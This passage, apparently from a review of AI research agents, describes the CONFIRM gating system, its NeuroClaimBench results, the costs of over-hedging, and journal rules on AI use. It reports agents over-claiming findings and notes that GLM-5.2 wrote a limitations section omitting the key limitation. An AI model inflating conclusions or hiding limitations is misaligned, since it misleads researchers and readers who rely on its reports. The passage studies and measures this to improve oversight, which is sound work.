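A stricter approach takes the decision to report a finding away from the model. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, apply it to brain imaging. The agent first writes a plan that names the comparison, the outcome, the expected direction, the datasets and the variables to adjust for. Software locks the plan before anyone sees a result, runs the analysis and applies five checks, which the developers call gates:

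- *Number of tests.* The effect must stay significant after correction for every test the agent ran. An agent that tried 20 subgroups would need a p-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 or less.
- *Confounding.* The analysis must adjust for any recorded difference in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or software version that goes along with the comparison.
- *Power.* The study must be large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations.
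- *Stability.* At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses must agree.
- *Replication.* The effect must be significant in the same direction in every replication dataset.

Users choose in advance between three standards. Screen applies the first two checks, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five.

To test the system, Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims that software can check against real imaging data. For 150 of them, the team deliberately introduced a flaw, such as comparing patients scanned mostly at one hospital with healthy people scanned mostly at another. Only 96 of the other 339 had clear enough evidence in the literature to be labelled. The main comparison used 46 of the labelled claims, each about a single brain measurement, and the 150 flawed ones.

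| Method | Share of the 150 flawed claims accepted | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LLM judge | 29% | 17 | 3 |
| Panel of three LLM critics | 23% | 15 | 2 |
| Significance in every dataset | 28% | 16 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 19 | 6 |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 15 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 15 | 2 |

Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to break the rules that CONFIRM checks, which makes the zero less impressive. Full did no better than the critics or the plain significance test on claims that the literature doesn't support. Nearly all of its advantage came from flaws involving differences between scanning sites. These made up about 97% of the flawed claims that the critics accepted, so the critics accepted only about one of the 108 claims with other flaws. They accepted the site-related claims even though they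 had the figures showing that site and diagnosis were associated.

Separate critics seem to be a partial remedy for over-claiming. The panel, whose roles included a statistician and a methodologist with a veto, accepted somewhat fewer flawed claims than the single judge, but also fewer supported ones. These differences could be due to chance. Adding CONFIRM's Full standard to the panel cut its acceptance of flawed claims from 23% to zero without rejecting any supported claim the panel had accepted.

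Specific criticism also helped more than general self-criticism when GPT-5.5 revised 215 rejected claims. Of the revisions that were then tested on unused data, 17% passed when CONFIRM had named the failed check, compared with 9% when the model had criticised its own work and 7% when it was told only that the claim had failed. One rejected claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The analysis hadn't adjusted for software versions, which varied with age. The claim passed once the model made that adjustment, so the original claim was unsupported rather than false.

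Training a model to match its wording to the evidence would address over-claiming more directly than any of these additions. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers should train the reasoning itself, and Eulig suggests rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. Neither study trained a model to test this.

### The cost of over-hedging

Any of these remedies can reduce over-claims by making an agent say less. To measure this effect, a grader needs claims that the evidence supports, and has to count how many of them the agent withholds or words too weakly. An agent that never concludes anything would get full marks on a test that contains only unsupported claims.

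CONFIRM's Full standard withheld 59% of the wider set of 51 claims that the literature supports, which includes patterns across the whole brain. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. Withholding was therefore mostly justified if the claims are judged against these datasets, but too cautious if they are judged against the literature. A replication can also fail because the second sample was too small. In such cases, "earlier studies found this effect, but we could not confirm it here" would be more useful to a reader than withholding the claim.

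On the 46 claims in the main comparison, the Full standard rejects four more claims that the literature doesn't support than the Screen standard does, but also four more that it does support. A researcher choosing targets for a first experiment might prefer Screen, and someone writing a treatment guideline would probably prefer Full.

StatefulDiscovery's review of the evidence had a similar drawback. It raised average support from 3.18 to 3.63, but the number of claims that scored well on both measures fell from 62 to 38. That number recovered to 64 only when the system also managed which patterns to pursue. An agent's claims can also be well supported but trivial. OpenEvolve, one of Chen and colleagues' comparison systems, had the best average support, at 4.78, but about a fifth of its claims only described which data were available or how the files were formatted.

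In medicine, declining to draw a conclusion can do harm, because a doctor still has to decide whether to treat. Suppose a trial with 40,000 patients found the same death rates as the small trial of drug X, 12% with the drug and 15% with placebo. If an agent calls the evidence insufficient and the doctor withholds the drug, about 30 more of every 1,000 such patients will die within 90 days. Hedging about side effects could also lead a patient to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, for example if an agent writes that a drug "may affect the liver" when the evidence firmly shows that it damages the liver. None of these experiments measured what doctors or patients did with an agent's answer, so the size of either harm is unknown.

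### What journals ask of authors

Journal rules address disclosure more directly than over-claims. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added guidance on AI in 2023. Authors must disclose how they used AI, may not list a chatbot as an author, and remain responsible for everything in the paper. They should also review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased. Authors are therefore responsible for an agent's over-claims, but the guidance doesn't include a method that they or editors could use to find them.

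Some rules target faults that are easier to verify than over-claiming. *PseudoBench* notes that the preprint server arXiv has tightened its submission rules and introduced posting bans in response to AI-written articles and invented references. A rule against invented references would not catch a paper that cites real sources but inflates its conclusion.

Older reporting guidelines address over-claiming more directly. CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, includes an interpretation consistent with the results and a discussion of limitations, whether a person or an AI drafted the text. But an agent can write a limitations section that omits the most important limitation, as GLM-5.2 did in its study of small businesses. Journals could also ask for the agent's analysis plan, with proof that it predates the results, and a log of every test the agent ran. Reviewers could then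 see whether a striking subgroup was the only one tested or the best of twenty. CONFIRM needs the same records to audit another agent's work.
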